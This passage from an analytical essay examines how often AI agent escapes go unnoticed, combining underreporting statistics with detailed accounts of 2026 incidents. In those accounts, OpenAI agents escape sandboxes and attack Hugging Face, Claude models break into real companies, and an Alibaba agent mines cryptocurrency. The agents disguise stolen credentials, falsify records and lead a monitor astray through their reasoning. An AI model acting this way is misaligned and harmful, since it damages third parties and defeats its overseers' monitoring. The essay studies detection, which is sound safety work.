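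Tracking the count over time does not generally solve the problem. In disease surveillance, *A marginal moment matching approach for fitting endemic-epidemic models* (2020) finds that models with different reporting probabilities can fit the same series of case counts almost equally well. Analysts often divide the counts by an assumed reporting probability, which works only if that assumption is reasonable. A rising count may mean that events have become more common or that a larger share of them is being reported.

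To get a finite Bayesian estimate of the expected number of true events, an analyst has to rule out very low detection probabilities, or at least treat them as unlikely. *A Bayesian Model of Underreporting for Sexual Assault on College Campuses* (Bradshaw and Blei, 2024) cites a result by Moreno and Girón that if we treat every reporting probability *p* from 0 to 1 as equally likely, and put a standard vague prior on the true rate, the expected number of true events is infinite. This is roughly because estimating the true number means dividing the reported number by *p*. Values of *p* close to zero give enormous answers, and there are enough such values to make the average infinite.

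Several kinds of outside information can separate the two quantities:

- A set of cases in which observers recorded every event. *A Hierarchical Framework for Correcting Under-Reporting in Count Data* (2018) notes that the reporting probability for such cases is known to be 1, which anchors the rest of the model.
- An independent estimate of the reporting probability or of the true rate. Bradshaw and Blei took theirs from a national survey that asks people about crimes whether or not they told the police.
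- Some factor that affects reporting but leaves the true rate alone, or the other way round. According to Brennan and colleagues, this can make the problem solvable in principle, though the estimates may still be poor. In a simulation with 50 data points, they could not tell whether reporting rose or fell with the factor that determined it.

An AI laboratory could get the first kind of information by choosing test runs at random and having people read the full transcripts. If the readers find 20 successful escapes and routine monitoring had caught one of them, d_s for routine monitoring is about 5%, though the estimate is rough with so few cases. Repeated searches by different methods can also help, because the overlap between their findings helps estimate how many escapes they all missed. Either approach can overlook a kind of escape that no reader recognises, which would make the estimate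 of d_s too high.

The record alone sets a minimum, since there were at least as many successes as people saw. Setting a maximum requires an argument that d_s is no lower than a stated value. For example, if d_s is at least 0.2, an empty record gives an upper bound of 15 expected successes.

### When nobody is left to keep a record

The most extreme case of missing evidence is an event that kills everyone who could have recorded it. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom argued in *Anthropic Shadow* (2010) that such events bias estimates of how often natural catastrophes occur, because people can study only a past that they or their ancestors survived. They used the term "anthropic shadow" for the possible histories that no observer could look back on.

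The simplest model used by Ćirković and colleagues, which Ćirković (2007) had already set out in *Evolutionary Catastrophes and the Goldilocks Problem*, involves one possible supervolcanic eruption that occurs with probability P and that humanity survives with probability Q. If P is 0.5 and Q is 0.1, then out of 1,000 planets like Earth, 500 have an eruption, and people survive on 50 of those. People also survive on the 500 planets without an eruption. Only 50 of the 550 inhabited planets, or one in eleven, therefore have an eruption in their past, although the true chance was one in two. Ćirković and colleagues called the ratio of the true chance to the observed rate, here 5.5, the overconfidence parameter. The ratio grows without limit as Q approaches zero, and they concluded that the historical record is no guide to the probability of an event that nobody could survive.

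The calculation uses the same odds formula, but Q replaces d_s, and d_f equals one. True odds of 1 to 1 become observed odds of 1 to 10.

Ćirković and colleagues used the argument against a well-known reassurance about particle colliders. Hut and Rees had reasoned that cosmic rays collide with more energy than any machine can produce, so if such collisions could destroy the Earth, they would have done it long ago. Ćirković and colleagues replied that nobody would be around to notice if they had, and preferred evidence that does not depend on our survival, such as the ages of other planets.

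In *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, Thomas (2024) argues that there is no such bias. He imagines Jack, who lives after a long series of generations. Before each generation there was a chance P of an eruption, and each eruption had a known chance of ending all life. Jack finds in the geological record that eruptions preceded, say, one generation in eleven. Thomas claims that Jack should conclude that P is close to one in eleven, just as he would if estimating a coin's bias.

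Thomas argues in stages. First, Jacob flips a coin many times while his dog watches. The dog has a known chance of barking each time the coin lands heads, but today it never barks. Jacob has seen every flip, so he knows how many heads there were. Given that number, the chance that the dog stays silent doesn't depend on the coin's bias, so he can ignore the dog when he estimates the bias. Next, Jill studies the Earth's history from Mars, where she is safe. For her, an eruption is like heads and a fatal eruption is like a bark, so she too should go by the observed frequency. Finally, Jack lives on Earth, and he and Jill can share all their information about the eruptions. Jack could not have lived to see a fatal one, but Thomas holds that he should still reach the same estimate as Jill, because what we should believe depends on the evidence we have, not on whether we could have had different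 evidence.

The 5.5 is a correct comparison of the true chance with the frequency that survivors will typically find, *given* that the true chance is one in two. Jack's question is different, because he doesn't know the true chance. He has to work it out, and his survival is part of the evidence. Thomas calls leaving out that evidence a form of base-rate neglect.

Let Q be 0.1 again, and suppose Jack's record covers 22 generations with two eruptions. He compares a high rate, P = 1/2, with a low one, P = 1/11. Life would very probably have ended by now under the high rate, so its survival favours the low rate by about 79,000 to 1. Among histories in which life survives, two eruptions is typical under the high rate and rather a lot under the low one, so the count favours the high rate by about 15 to 1. Together the evidence favours the low rate by about 5,000 to 1. Jack would get exactly the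 same ratio by treating the eruptions as two heads in 22 flips. Ćirković and colleagues were right about the second effect, but the first outweighs it.

Thomas finds the same omission in a 2019 estimate of humanity's natural extinction rate by Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall. Our species has survived for about 200,000 years, which favours an extinction rate of one in 100 million per year over 7 in 100,000 by a factor of a million. Snyder-Beattie and his colleagues considered whether this evidence might be an illusion, since a species may need a very long time before its members can study their past. Thomas replies that reaching that stage is itself evidence of a low extinction rate. When he includes all the evidence in their model, he gets the factor of a million again.

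He acknowledges that his argument relies on a disputed premise about when people should match their beliefs to known chances. Trammell, commenting on Rose's *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (2024), a forum post about the paper, checked whether rival theories of anthropic reasoning would change the result. He took a yearly extinction risk that was equally likely to be 1/2 or 1/10. After one year of survival, the probability of the higher risk was 36% under both main theories, the same as under ordinary updating.

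Another commenter, Lukas Finnveden, found that one of the theories gives about 38% if there are two planets. Trammell attributed the difference to the doomsday argument, a separate puzzle about whether we should expect to live in a world with few people. To restore the full shadow, one would have to assume that somebody is alive today and then compare only the worlds where that is true. Neither Trammell nor Finnveden knew of anyone who had defended such a rule. Thomas's position seems stronger, at least for estimating rates from a complete record.

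### Hidden events with surviving observers

Thomas's argument doesn't rule out bias from hidden AI escapes, as a small change to his example shows. Suppose Jacob writes the result of each flip on a slip of paper, and the dog, instead of barking, carries off nine in ten of the slips marked "heads". After 1,000 flips of a fair coin, Jacob has 500 slips marked "tails" and 50 marked "heads". Heads make up one in eleven of his slips, the same figure as on the inhabited planets. This time he should multiply that figure by 5.5 to get the true frequency of one half.

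In the original example, Jacob saw every flip. Now some heads have occurred that he has no record of. Jack's record of eruptions is complete as well, because any fatal eruption would have prevented his existence, so he knows that there were none. By contrast, an AI escape that nobody noticed did happen, and the people trying to count escapes are still alive. Statisticians would treat this as an ordinary missing-data problem. Ćirković and colleagues separate the anthropic shadow from "classical" selection effects, such as erosion wiping out the traces of old impacts, and unnoticed escapes are a classical effect too. Jill on Mars, reading the same public reports as everyone on Earth, would undercount escapes by just as much.

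If Jacob remembers flipping the coin 1,000 times and knows that the dog takes only heads, he can work out that the 450 missing slips were all heads. AI labs know how many test runs they have done, but this doesn't help them in the same way, because a run with an unnoticed escape stays in the files and looks like a run in which nothing happened.

The dispute does matter for escapes that lead to human extinction, because nobody would survive to record one. On Thomas's view, our survival is evidence that such escapes are rare, but the strength of that evidence depends on how long systems capable of one have existed. If such systems had existed for three years, the 95% upper bound on the rate of these escapes would be one a year.

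## How the escapes disclosed in 2026 were noticed

The formulas so far treat detection as one event that either happens or doesn't. In the best-documented escape of 2026, OpenAI's staff noticed parts of it four times in eight weeks, and Hugging Face noticed another part, before anyone realised the parts were connected.

### Sightings at OpenAI before the attack

During training and testing, OpenAI's agents worked in sandboxes, many of which had no internet access. The agents still needed to install software, so OpenAI ran a package server, JFrog's Artifactory, which fetched software from the internet and passed it on to them. The quiet agent in the invented example escaped through this kind of trusted server.

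OpenAI's technical report on the incident describes how agents put the server to other uses. On 8 May, an agent in training received a spreadsheet task that depended on Google Drive files it could not open. It tried to make Artifactory fetch them and failed, but left a file on the server in the process. Four days later, another agent that was missing a file left a note there asking other agents for it. The next day, more agents found such notes and added their own, so the server became a message board. By 26 May, agents could make Artifactory send requests to the internet on their behalf, which took them across the boundary.

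An internal OpenAI team noticed almost at once, when it saw an agent using the message board and instances of forbidden internet access. The team knew the agent was OpenAI's own, so attribution took no extra work. The public heard about the May events in early August, in a conference talk. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) gives a chronology compiled from that talk. On 26 August, three months after the sighting, OpenAI acknowledged that a team had seen some of the activity at the time.

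On the same day in May, other agents were using a browsing service that OpenAI provided for some tasks. They found six Hugging Face login tokens that users had exposed online, and used them to create a private dataset and run a small relay program on Hugging Face's site. These agents had a permitted route to the internet, so this was arguably misuse of access rather than an escape. OpenAI has found no evidence that this incident was connected with the July attack. Hugging Face's July disclosure doesn't mention the May incident, which happened seven weeks earlier.

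The next alarm came a month later, on 27 June, when a monitoring tool reported a port sweep, in which a program tries many network connections to learn which ones succeed. The day before, agents taking ExploitGym, a test of whether AI models can find and exploit software flaws, had used a flaw in Artifactory itself to become its administrators. Responders traced the sweep to the ExploitGym run and saw that agents were also using Artifactory as a message board and as a route to other machines. The staff on call advised that the run did not need to stop.

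OpenAI doesn't give their reasons. One likely difficulty is that most signs of hacking have an innocent explanation during a test of hacking skill, so an alert that would cause alarm elsewhere can look like the test working as planned.

The run went on for another week. Late on 4 July, the agents' traffic overloaded the Artifactory server, which stopped working. After an alert on 5 July, responders investigated the cause and found an administrator account that agents had created, unauthorised programs and changed settings. They concluded that somebody had taken full control of the server, and agents had in fact held that control for nine days.

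OpenAI took the server offline, blocked the route the agents had used, told JFrog about the flaw and built a new copy of the server, which wiped the message board. The company restarted the tests on 7 July. Agents reached the internet again just after midnight (UTC) on 8 July, less than two days after the new server came online.

According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the leaders in charge of the July response did not know about the message board or understand what communication between agents meant for containment. Yet responders had identified the board eight days earlier, and another team had seen it in May. OpenAI now accepts that some of these signals should have triggered an earlier response.

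For an event to reach the record, somebody must therefore also judge that it is serious and tell the people who can act on it. This means the detection probability in the formulas depends on what counts as detection. OpenAI detected the May escape within about a day if detection means that at least one employee saw something irregular, but not until 20 July if it means that the company understood that its agents were getting out of their sandboxes and working together.

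### One intrusion, seen from both ends

On 8 July, agents set up a second message board by writing messages into folder names. The next day, an agent broke out of its sandbox and used Artifactory to get round OpenAI's controls on outgoing traffic. On 10 July, another agent found 14 working Hugging Face credentials in a public dataset and posted them on the board.

The break-in at Hugging Face lasted from 11 to 13 July. Agents ran commands on 41 of the workers that process datasets for the site, gained full control of at least one machine and downloaded four private code repositories. They went from a single worker to administrative access across several clusters of machines in less than 13 hours.

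Hugging Face found the intrusion itself. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that the company uses a language model to sort through security signals, and that several signals together pointed to a break-in. The company shut the agents out on Monday 13 July, about two days after they first extracted its credentials. It has since changed its alerting so that a serious signal reaches a person within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests that the weekend delayed its response.

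By then the attack was already fading. Most of the agents on the message board had stopped running at about 01:30 on 12 July, probably because some process at OpenAI ended their runs for unrelated reasons. Some of the remaining agents noticed that their stolen credentials had stopped working. One decided that the service was probably overloaded and chose to wait for it to recover.

To work out what had happened, Hugging Face first tried commercial AI models, but their safety filters blocked requests containing real attack commands, so it switched to GLM-5.2, an open model it could run on its own machines. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes at length from the company's later timeline, which covers about 17,600 actions. Much of the timeline comes from logs that the agents had left on an outside machine they were using as a base. Hugging Face retrieved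 those logs while fighting off the intrusion. Without them, it would have had to rely much more on its own records, which covered only its end of the attack.

When Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July, it could tell that an autonomous AI system had carried it out, but not which one. It suggested that the attacker had either bypassed the safeguards on a commercial model or used an open model without any. Both explanations implied that somebody had set out to attack the company, but the agents came from OpenAI's own safety testing, and nobody there had told them to attack Hugging Face.

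OpenAI read the announcement and contacted Hugging Face on 17 July as a customer, to ask whether the break-in had affected OpenAI's data. The agents' message board, which held the attack plans and the stolen credentials, was still on OpenAI's server.

An alert about different activity exposed the connection. At 12:03 on 19 July, OpenAI's monitoring tool reported unusual use of credentials linked to Artifactory. The agents responsible were in a separate test run and used a different internal model. They had found a stolen signing key that earlier agents had left on the server and used it to make themselves administrators again.

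Responders began stopping the test runs at 17:37, five and a half hours after the alert. During that time, the agents gained control of a research cluster and read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool. OpenAI describes no attempt to use those credentials against the tool. In its timeline, OpenAI also lists a clean-up at 17:11 that deleted some of the agents' programs from the cluster, but does not say whether agents or staff carried it out.

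On 20 July, responders searched an outside storage account that the agents had used and found Hugging Face credentials in it. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face again, this time to ask it to replace the credentials. Hugging Face answered that it had already replaced two of them because its attacker had taken them. Its investigators had also found the same storage account and the network name of OpenAI's Artifactory server. The next day, OpenAI (2026) announced that its models were responsible.

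This discovery depended less on luck than the sequence of events may suggest. If Hugging Face had missed the break-in, OpenAI would still have found the credentials on 20 July and warned it. Hugging Face would also have had OpenAI's server name in its evidence even without the alert of 19 July. But all this evidence came from agents doing something conspicuous to a company's live systems. The agents that had only reached the internet in May left no such evidence outside OpenAI.

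### What outside investigators could check

OpenAI invited two METR staff members and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, to examine the agents' behaviour. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes their six days on OpenAI's premises over three visits. They had planned on two days, but gaps in the first set of data led to two further visits, and they revised their account substantially each time.

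They found that roughly 1,200 agents used the main message board between 8 and 13 July and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face. After one agent showed that it could read files from Hugging Face's servers, participation among the agents then active on the board rose from about 20% to over 90%.

These numbers count the agents that used the board, not all the agents that escaped. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents in these tests. It chose the first 285 or so transcripts by searching for signs of the intrusion, and the later set of 1,196 by searching for the prefix that agents put on their messages. Wijk and his colleagues checked the second set by taking 100 random messages and looking for the agents that had written them. They concluded that the agents in the set were responsible for well over 95% of the activity on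 the board, though the transcripts captured only a little over 90% of it because many had gaps. This is good evidence that they missed few of the agents that talked to one another. Neither the prefix search nor the check would have found an agent that escaped on its own and never posted.

The agents had falsified parts of some records, and the investigators could not rule out subtler falsifications that they had missed.

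OpenAI limited the investigation to 26 June through 13 July, and nearly all the data came from 7 July or later. The investigation did not cover the message board of May, the takeover of the research cluster on 19 July, OpenAI's safeguards, OpenAI's own investigation, or whether the incident was part of a broader pattern. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the published report, but Wijk and colleagues state that nothing it removed was important to their conclusions, except where they noted otherwise.

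As a result, the investigators could confirm much of what the agents did but very little about who noticed them. OpenAI is the only source for the May sighting and for the advice to let the June run continue. It had little reason to invent these accounts, since they show it missing chances to stop the attack. It also brought in outside advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, to validate its key findings. But nobody independent has looked for other sightings that were discussed only within a team.

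OpenAI also argues that it could have caught the attack sooner. It has automated monitors that read a model's written reasoning for signs of misconduct, but did not run them on these tests. OpenAI calculates that its current monitoring would have alerted security staff more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face.

This shows that the agents' written reasoning revealed what they were doing. It is weaker evidence about how well the monitors would detect a new kind of escape, because OpenAI had used the incident to make them better at recognising this sort of behaviour. Someone would also have had to respond to an alert, and the alert of 27 June did not stop the run. OpenAI has since changed the default, so staff are now expected to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that a severe alert is a false alarm.

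### Other ways that escapes came to light

In April 2026, an Anthropic researcher learned that a Claude Mythos model had escaped its sandbox by receiving an email from the model itself. The model's instructions were to try to escape and to contact the researcher if it succeeded. Detection was certain because reporting the escape was part of the task, so the case is not evidence of how often people notice uninstructed escapes.

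A firewall flagged a burst of suspicious traffic, including signs of cryptocurrency mining, from servers where Alibaba was training an agent. The team at first suspected a configuration error or an outside intruder. But the alerts kept recurring, and when the researchers compared their timing with the training records, they found that the traffic coincided with the agent's actions. The agent had opened a connection to an outside address and diverted computing power to mining. The traffic was easy to detect, but the team could trace it to the agent only because they had kept detailed records of what it did and when, which a victim outside the company would not have had.

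On 20 July, OpenAI disclosed the escape of the model that had posted to GitHub, as Axios noted the following day. OpenAI's responders were connecting another escape to Hugging Face on the day of the disclosure. The June escape to the Australian statistics portal and the incidents that Anthropic found in its stored transcripts took much longer to come to light.

### Failure or noise

The table lists what revealed each case. "None described" means that the developer's account mentions no attempt to hide, though there may have been one.

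| Case | What succeeded | Who noticed | How long it took | Attempts to hide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents in training, May | Reached the internet through Artifactory | An internal OpenAI team | About a day at most, but the news did not reach the leaders of the July response | None described |
| OpenAI agents under test, 26 June to 4 July | Took control of Artifactory | A monitoring tool, then responders to the outage | One day for the port sweep, nine for the takeover | None described |
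| Attack on Hugging Face, July | Entered live systems and copied private data | Hugging Face's anomaly detection | About two days, and nine to identify OpenAI's models | Often from automated checks, rarely from people |
| OpenAI research cluster, 19 July | Took control of the cluster | A monitoring tool | The same day | Unclear |
| Australian statistics portal, June | Reached an outside government site | OpenAI | 54 days | Not known |
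| Alibaba agent in training | Opened an outside connection and mined cryptocurrency | A firewall | Several alerts before the team identified the agent | Not known |
| Claude Mythos model, April | Got out and sent an email | The researcher who received it | As soon as the email arrived | None, since its task was to report |

In every row, the system had got past some barrier or gained some forbidden access, as in most of the incidents on Bouke's list. Blocked attempts seem to have attracted even less attention. OpenAI's timeline includes the failed attempt of 8 May, three failed requests to outside addresses on 6 July, just after the server was rebuilt, and the agent that ran into the traffic controls on 9 July. OpenAI mentions no alert from any of them, and they are in the timeline because investigators later went back through the logs.

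d_f may have been low in this environment, perhaps no higher than d_s. Neither can be calculated, because OpenAI has not published how many attempts its controls blocked.

More of the detections happened because agents did a lot in a short time, which produced signs such as a port sweep, an overloaded server, a burst of traffic and a strange pattern of credential use. None of these alarms was a direct response to an agent crossing the boundary. When agents reached the internet through Artifactory, their requests went out through a server that was allowed online, and OpenAI doesn't describe any automatic alert from that.

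Some of the agents' successes produced no obvious signs. Starting on 9 July, one group got Artifactory to store their own program under a trusted program's name, so any machine requesting the trusted program could have received theirs. OpenAI found no evidence that any machine had run it. The signing key that agents stole on 13 July stayed on the server for six days before other agents used it. Agents also looked inside two accounts on outside services without changing anything. After the alert of 19 July, responders removed 22 administrator accounts that models had created.

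OpenAI discovered most of the quiet successes because it was already investigating a noisier incident. Its wider review also found a few outside accounts that agents had accessed during other tests. Investigators have a fair chance of finding a quiet success if it shares a server, a credential or a message board with a noisy incident. Otherwise, somebody has to find it by searching the logs without a particular reason to suspect it. The quiet successes on record are therefore mostly those connected to noisy incidents, and their number depends on how thoroughly a developer investigates after an alarm.

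The agents were noisy partly because they were failing at their assigned tasks. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board were among those 198. Agents stuck on tasks like these kept looking for other ways to pass, and the more reasoning OpenAI allowed them, the more likely they were to join the board.

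Within hours of setting up the main board, the agents had worked out how to generate the correct answer to any task. They didn't submit these answers, because they expected the scorer to check how an answer was obtained and reject any they had not earned. OpenAI's scorer had no such check and tested only the answer itself. According to Wijk and his colleagues, the agents could have achieved a perfect score by submitting the answers they had. Instead, they attacked Hugging Face, mainly to learn more about the check they expected.

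The agents' precautions at Hugging Face were as short-sighted as Cotra's account would suggest. When a Hugging Face scanner rejected a file that contained a stolen credential, one agent disguised the credential and tried again. Other agents looked for connections that Hugging Face would not recognise as coming from a proxy.

If the agents had understood the scorer, one of them could have reached the internet on 8 July, read how the test generated its answers and submitted a correct answer that evening. It would have passed its task and ended its run, with no reason to steal credentials, recruit hundreds of other agents or touch Hugging Face. OpenAI would have recorded a correct answer to a task that no model had solved before, which might have made somebody suspicious. On an easier task, the result would have looked like an ordinary pass.

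Known escapes may therefore overrepresent agents that got out but did not find what they wanted. An agent that quickly finds what it wants stops and leaves less evidence. Unlike the bias in the argument from waiting, this one does not require agents to be patient or to want to deceive people.

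## What searches of stored logs found

An agent that escapes, finds its answer and stops may set off no alarm, but its run leaves a transcript that a later search can find. The searchers apply the same test to each of a known number of runs and count the escapes. The share of those escapes that anybody had already noticed gives an estimate of the detection probability, which nobody can work out from a list of reported incidents.

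Searching stored logs comes closer than any other method to measuring unseen escapes directly. It can still undercount them, because it misses any escape that isn't in a saved log or that whoever reads the log doesn't recognise.

### From 141,006 runs to 481 million transcripts

OpenAI's announcement on 21 July that its models had attacked Hugging Face prompted Anthropic to search its own files. It began on 23 July with 141,006 cybersecurity evaluation runs in which it believed Claude could have obtained internet access. It stopped all such evaluations the same day, after finding transcripts in which Claude might have got online. By the next day it had identified three incidents in six runs.

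Anthropic wanted to disclose the incidents quickly, so it relied on an AI agent to search the transcripts in July. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that this search missed a set of transcripts from tests that also turned out to have internet access. Staff found the set in August while assembling files for METR, and scanning it revealed a fourth incident, from January. The July search apparently never covered the January transcript. If so, the miss was due to a gap in coverage and is little evidence of how well the agent recognised escapes in the transcripts it did read.

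Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. These included everything from its Frontier Red Team, which tests models for dangerous abilities, as well as transcripts from training environments, helper agents and many evaluations unrelated to hacking. A first pass picked out 9.2 million transcripts, or about 1.9%, with signs of internet access, such as web addresses and public IP addresses, and Claude then reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents again and, Anthropic reports, "no other cases of similar or worse severity".

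All four incidents were break-ins. An agent that got online, looked up the answer to its test question and touched nothing else would also have escaped, but its escape would probably not meet that standard of severity. Anthropic gives no count of such cases. The transcript of the quiet agent in the invented example could therefore be among the 9.2 million that Claude reviewed and still not be counted in the published total.

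### Seven runs that nobody had noticed

The incidents all happened in capture-the-flag challenges built by Irregular, a company that tests AI models' hacking skills for several developers. According to its instructions, Claude had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left a connection open. Each run took between 10 and 34 hours of active work. Anthropic does not give a date for every run, so the table shows only limits for some intervals.

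| Model | What it did | When it happened | When Anthropic found it | Time unnoticed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 (one run) | Gained administrator access to an outsider's system and read one person's details | January | August | Six to eight months |
| Claude Opus 4.7 (four runs) | Attacked a real company with nearly the same name as its fictional target | April at the earliest | 24 July | Less than four months |
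| Claude Mythos 5 (one run) | Published a malicious package on PyPI, then entered a security company's database | April at the earliest | 24 July | Less than four months |
| Internal research model (one run) | Broke into an unrelated company's application | June, judging by a date in its written reasoning | 24 July | Three to eight weeks |

The Opus 4.6 version made its target unreachable by giving it a network address that clashed with another machine's, then tried to abandon the task. The command for giving up didn't work because of another misconfiguration. The model tried to give up seven more times during the run, but it also looked for other ways to reach the target and found the open connection. On an outsider's machine, it found a file containing a password, which it used to become an administrator, collect more credentials and change the system's settings. The run ended only when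 the model used up its token budget, the amount of text it was allowed to process.

Opus 4.7 had to find a user's name inside a fictional company's chat application. In the run that Anthropic studied most closely, the model took about 1,800 actions against the intended target before it discovered the real company. It then downloaded the email addresses of the company's users, read their data and deleted an account.

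After 24 hours, the test environment automatically shut down the machine that the internal research model was targeting. The model spent a long time testing whether the internet it could reach was real, wrongly concluded that it was a replica, and attacked a neighbouring system that it believed was another contestant's target.

Mythos 5 got online much sooner, at about the 30th of its 1,881 actions. A document in the exercise told employees to install a Python package that did not exist, so the model set out to publish a malicious one under that name. It spent most of its run registering an account. It needed a phone number to get an email address, and tried to find cryptocurrency to pay for the number. Eventually it found an email provider that didn't require one.

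Three of the four incidents began with an agent that could not complete its task as set. The most noticeable OpenAI agents were stuck in the same way, so stuck agents might simply be easier to notice. Because a log search does not depend on agents being noticed, its results suggest that being stuck also makes agents more likely to break into systems. But the severity standard could produce the same pattern, since an agent that found its answer on the first website it opened would have had no reason to attack anyone.

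Hardly anyone outside Anthropic had noticed the activity. Anthropic had reached two of the three affected organisations by the time it published its July account, and neither had detected it. PyPI had removed the malicious package automatically. Anthropic believes that all 15 machines that ran the package belonged to security companies, which install new packages in isolated environments to check them for malware. Neither PyPI nor the owners of those machines traced the package to an AI model.

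Investigators reading Opus 4.7's log also found that it had come across signs of earlier intruders. The real company's system already contained users with addresses such as "ctf@example.com", which Anthropic suspects other AI agents had left there.

Routine monitoring had noticed none of the four break-ins, which gives a rough estimate of the detection probability. If each break-in had the same independent chance of being noticed, the 95% upper limit on that chance is 53%, because a higher chance would produce four misses in a row less than 5% of the time. The true figure was probably much lower, since Anthropic acknowledges that it had no real-time monitoring of these logs. It has since introduced monitors that halt a test or training run when a model probes its sandbox or unexpectedly gets online, so the estimate applies only to the earlier period.

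### The rate and its denominator

Three incidents in 141,006 runs is a rate of one in 47,002, but with so few cases, chance alone makes that rate very uncertain. Under a Poisson model, the 95% confidence interval for the expected number of incidents is about 0.62 to 8.8, which is a rate between about one in 228,000 and one in 16,000.

Counting six runs rather than three incidents would overstate the evidence, because four of the runs used the same challenge and attacked the same company. The three incidents were not fully independent either, since they all happened in one partner's environments.

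The fourth incident cannot simply be added to the other three, because it came from transcripts that the July search had missed, and Anthropic has not published how many it missed. The rate of one in 120 million, found by dividing the four incidents by the 481 million transcripts, means very little because most of those transcripts had nothing to do with hacking, and many may have come from systems that offered no way to escape.

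The useful denominator for a rate of this kind is the number of runs in which the agent had an open route to the internet, a target it could not reach by permitted means, and enough time to look elsewhere. If, for example, only 10,000 of the 141,006 runs met these conditions, the rate among them would be one in 3,333, and the other 131,006 runs would be almost no evidence of what an agent does when it can get out.

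The rate can be much higher when every agent is online, as in the UK AI Security Institute's test. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs (21%). Those runs were not escapes, because the agents were allowed online, and "unsanctioned actions" covers more than break-ins. Still, the difference between one in five and one in 47,002 is far too large to be due to chance.

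All these tests also ran without the safeguards that come with Anthropic's released models. Anthropic checked the three July incidents against the classifiers that block hacking requests in its public products and found that the classifiers would have stopped all three. The rate therefore can't be applied to ordinary customers, who get those safeguards and rarely ask for a cyberattack.

It also does not show what share of escape attempts succeed, because Anthropic has not published the number of runs in which Claude tried to get out and failed.

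### Estimating what both searches missed

Two searches of the same files can give some evidence about what neither found. The method, called capture–recapture estimation, comes from counting wild animals. Suppose an ecologist catches 100 fish in a lake, tags them, puts them back, and later catches another 100. If 20 of the second catch have tags, the first catch was probably about a fifth of the lake's fish, so the lake holds about 500.

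In general, if the first search finds n₁ cases, the second finds n₂ and m cases appear in both, the estimated total is:

total = n₁ × n₂ / m

Anthropic's July search found three incidents, and its wider search found those three and one more. The estimated total is 3 × 4 / 3 = 4, which would mean the wider search missed none.

That offers little reassurance because it rests on three incidents. A search with only a 37% chance of finding any given incident would still find all three again about 5% of the time. If the wider search was that poor, the four incidents it found would imply a total of about 11.

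A more serious problem is that the formula is valid only if the searches are independent, meaning that an incident found by the first is no more likely than any other to be found by the second. This condition isn't met, because some escapes are easier to recognise than others. Suppose there are ten blatant incidents and ten subtle ones, and each search has a 90% chance of finding any blatant one and a 10% chance of finding any subtle one. Each search will find ten on average, with about 8.2 in common, and the formula will give a total of about 12 instead of 20. If neither search can recognise subtle incidents at all, the estimate falls to ten, however many subtle ones there are.

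Anthropic's searches shared several blind spots of this kind. AI did much of the reading in both. Both looked for signs that an agent had reached the internet, and those signs might be absent if an agent broke into another machine on the company's own network. Anthropic also knew about all four incidents before it began the wider search, so its designers knew what they hoped to find again. All of this makes the overlap larger than it would have been for two independent searches, which lowers the estimate.

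The formula can also give too high an estimate if two teams search mostly different files, because they will have few finds in common. That is unlikely to have happened here, since the wider search found everything the first one had. The estimate of four is best treated as a lower bound, and it adds nothing to the count of four incidents that Anthropic had already found.

A second search would be more informative if the people doing it didn't know the first results and used a method that didn't start from signs of internet access. Searchers could also plant transcripts of staged escapes among the real transcripts and count how many the reviewers find. This would measure the detection rate only for the kinds of escape that somebody thought to stage.

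### The same transcripts, read again

Someone who finds the right log can also misread it. In its July account, Anthropic judged that the first three incidents were closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' alignment (how well their behaviour matches what their developers intend). It reasoned that the models had been told they would be in a simulation and arguably had good grounds for treating what they found as part of it. By 31 August, Anthropic was describing a failure of operational security and two problems in the models themselves.

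On 9 September, Anthropic called the two problems biased reasoning and recklessness. The models had interpreted evidence in whatever way let them carry on, and had kept trying to solve the task even when this could do harm. The company wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on what Claude said they were.

The clearest evidence for the change came from the Mythos 5 transcript. Anthropic showed other copies of Mythos 5 the output of each command the model had run, without the surrounding context, and they judged 79% of these outputs to be probably from real systems. During the run, the model had clearly acknowledged such evidence as real in only three cases, about 1% of its actions. Early on, it wrote that uploading the package would be a real-world attack if the internet were real, but then convinced itself otherwise.

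The internal research model had looked better in July because it stopped when it recognised a real company. Anthropic took this as a tentative sign that newer models behave more responsibly, but its later simulated re-runs suggested that the model had stopped partly by luck.

A search that relies on the model's own words to decide which runs are suspicious can miss escapes. Anthropic tested one of its existing monitors, in which a Claude model reads transcripts afterward, on the three July incidents. The monitor would probably have missed Mythos 5 completely. It flagged about 1% of the model's actions, because the written reasoning led it to conclude that the environment was simulated and the actions therefore harmless. When Anthropic removed the reasoning and left only the commands and their results, the monitor flagged about 50%.

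The internal research model's reasoning had the opposite effect. The monitor would have caught that run, but probably only because the model wrote in its reasoning about the harm it had done. The monitor flagged none of the commands or results, perhaps because they didn't clearly show that anyone had been harmed. Removing the reasoning would therefore make one kind of escape easier to catch and another harder, so a careful search would have to read each transcript with and without it.

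Mythos 5 misled the monitor, but as far as anyone can tell, it wasn't trying to. Anthropic found no attempt by Claude to conceal evidence of its actions in any of the four incidents. This is good news about those seven runs, but it also means we know only that the searches can find escapes that nobody tried to hide. An agent trying to deceive a log reader could give innocent reasons for its commands, or make the transcript show a command that it had not run, as some of OpenAI's agents did in July. Nobody knows how many such runs this kind of search would catch.

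The finding also comes from the same logs, and a successfully falsified transcript would have shown no concealment. The investigators had other methods, including tools that translate some of a model's internal activity into text, but they used these in depth only on incidents they had already found.

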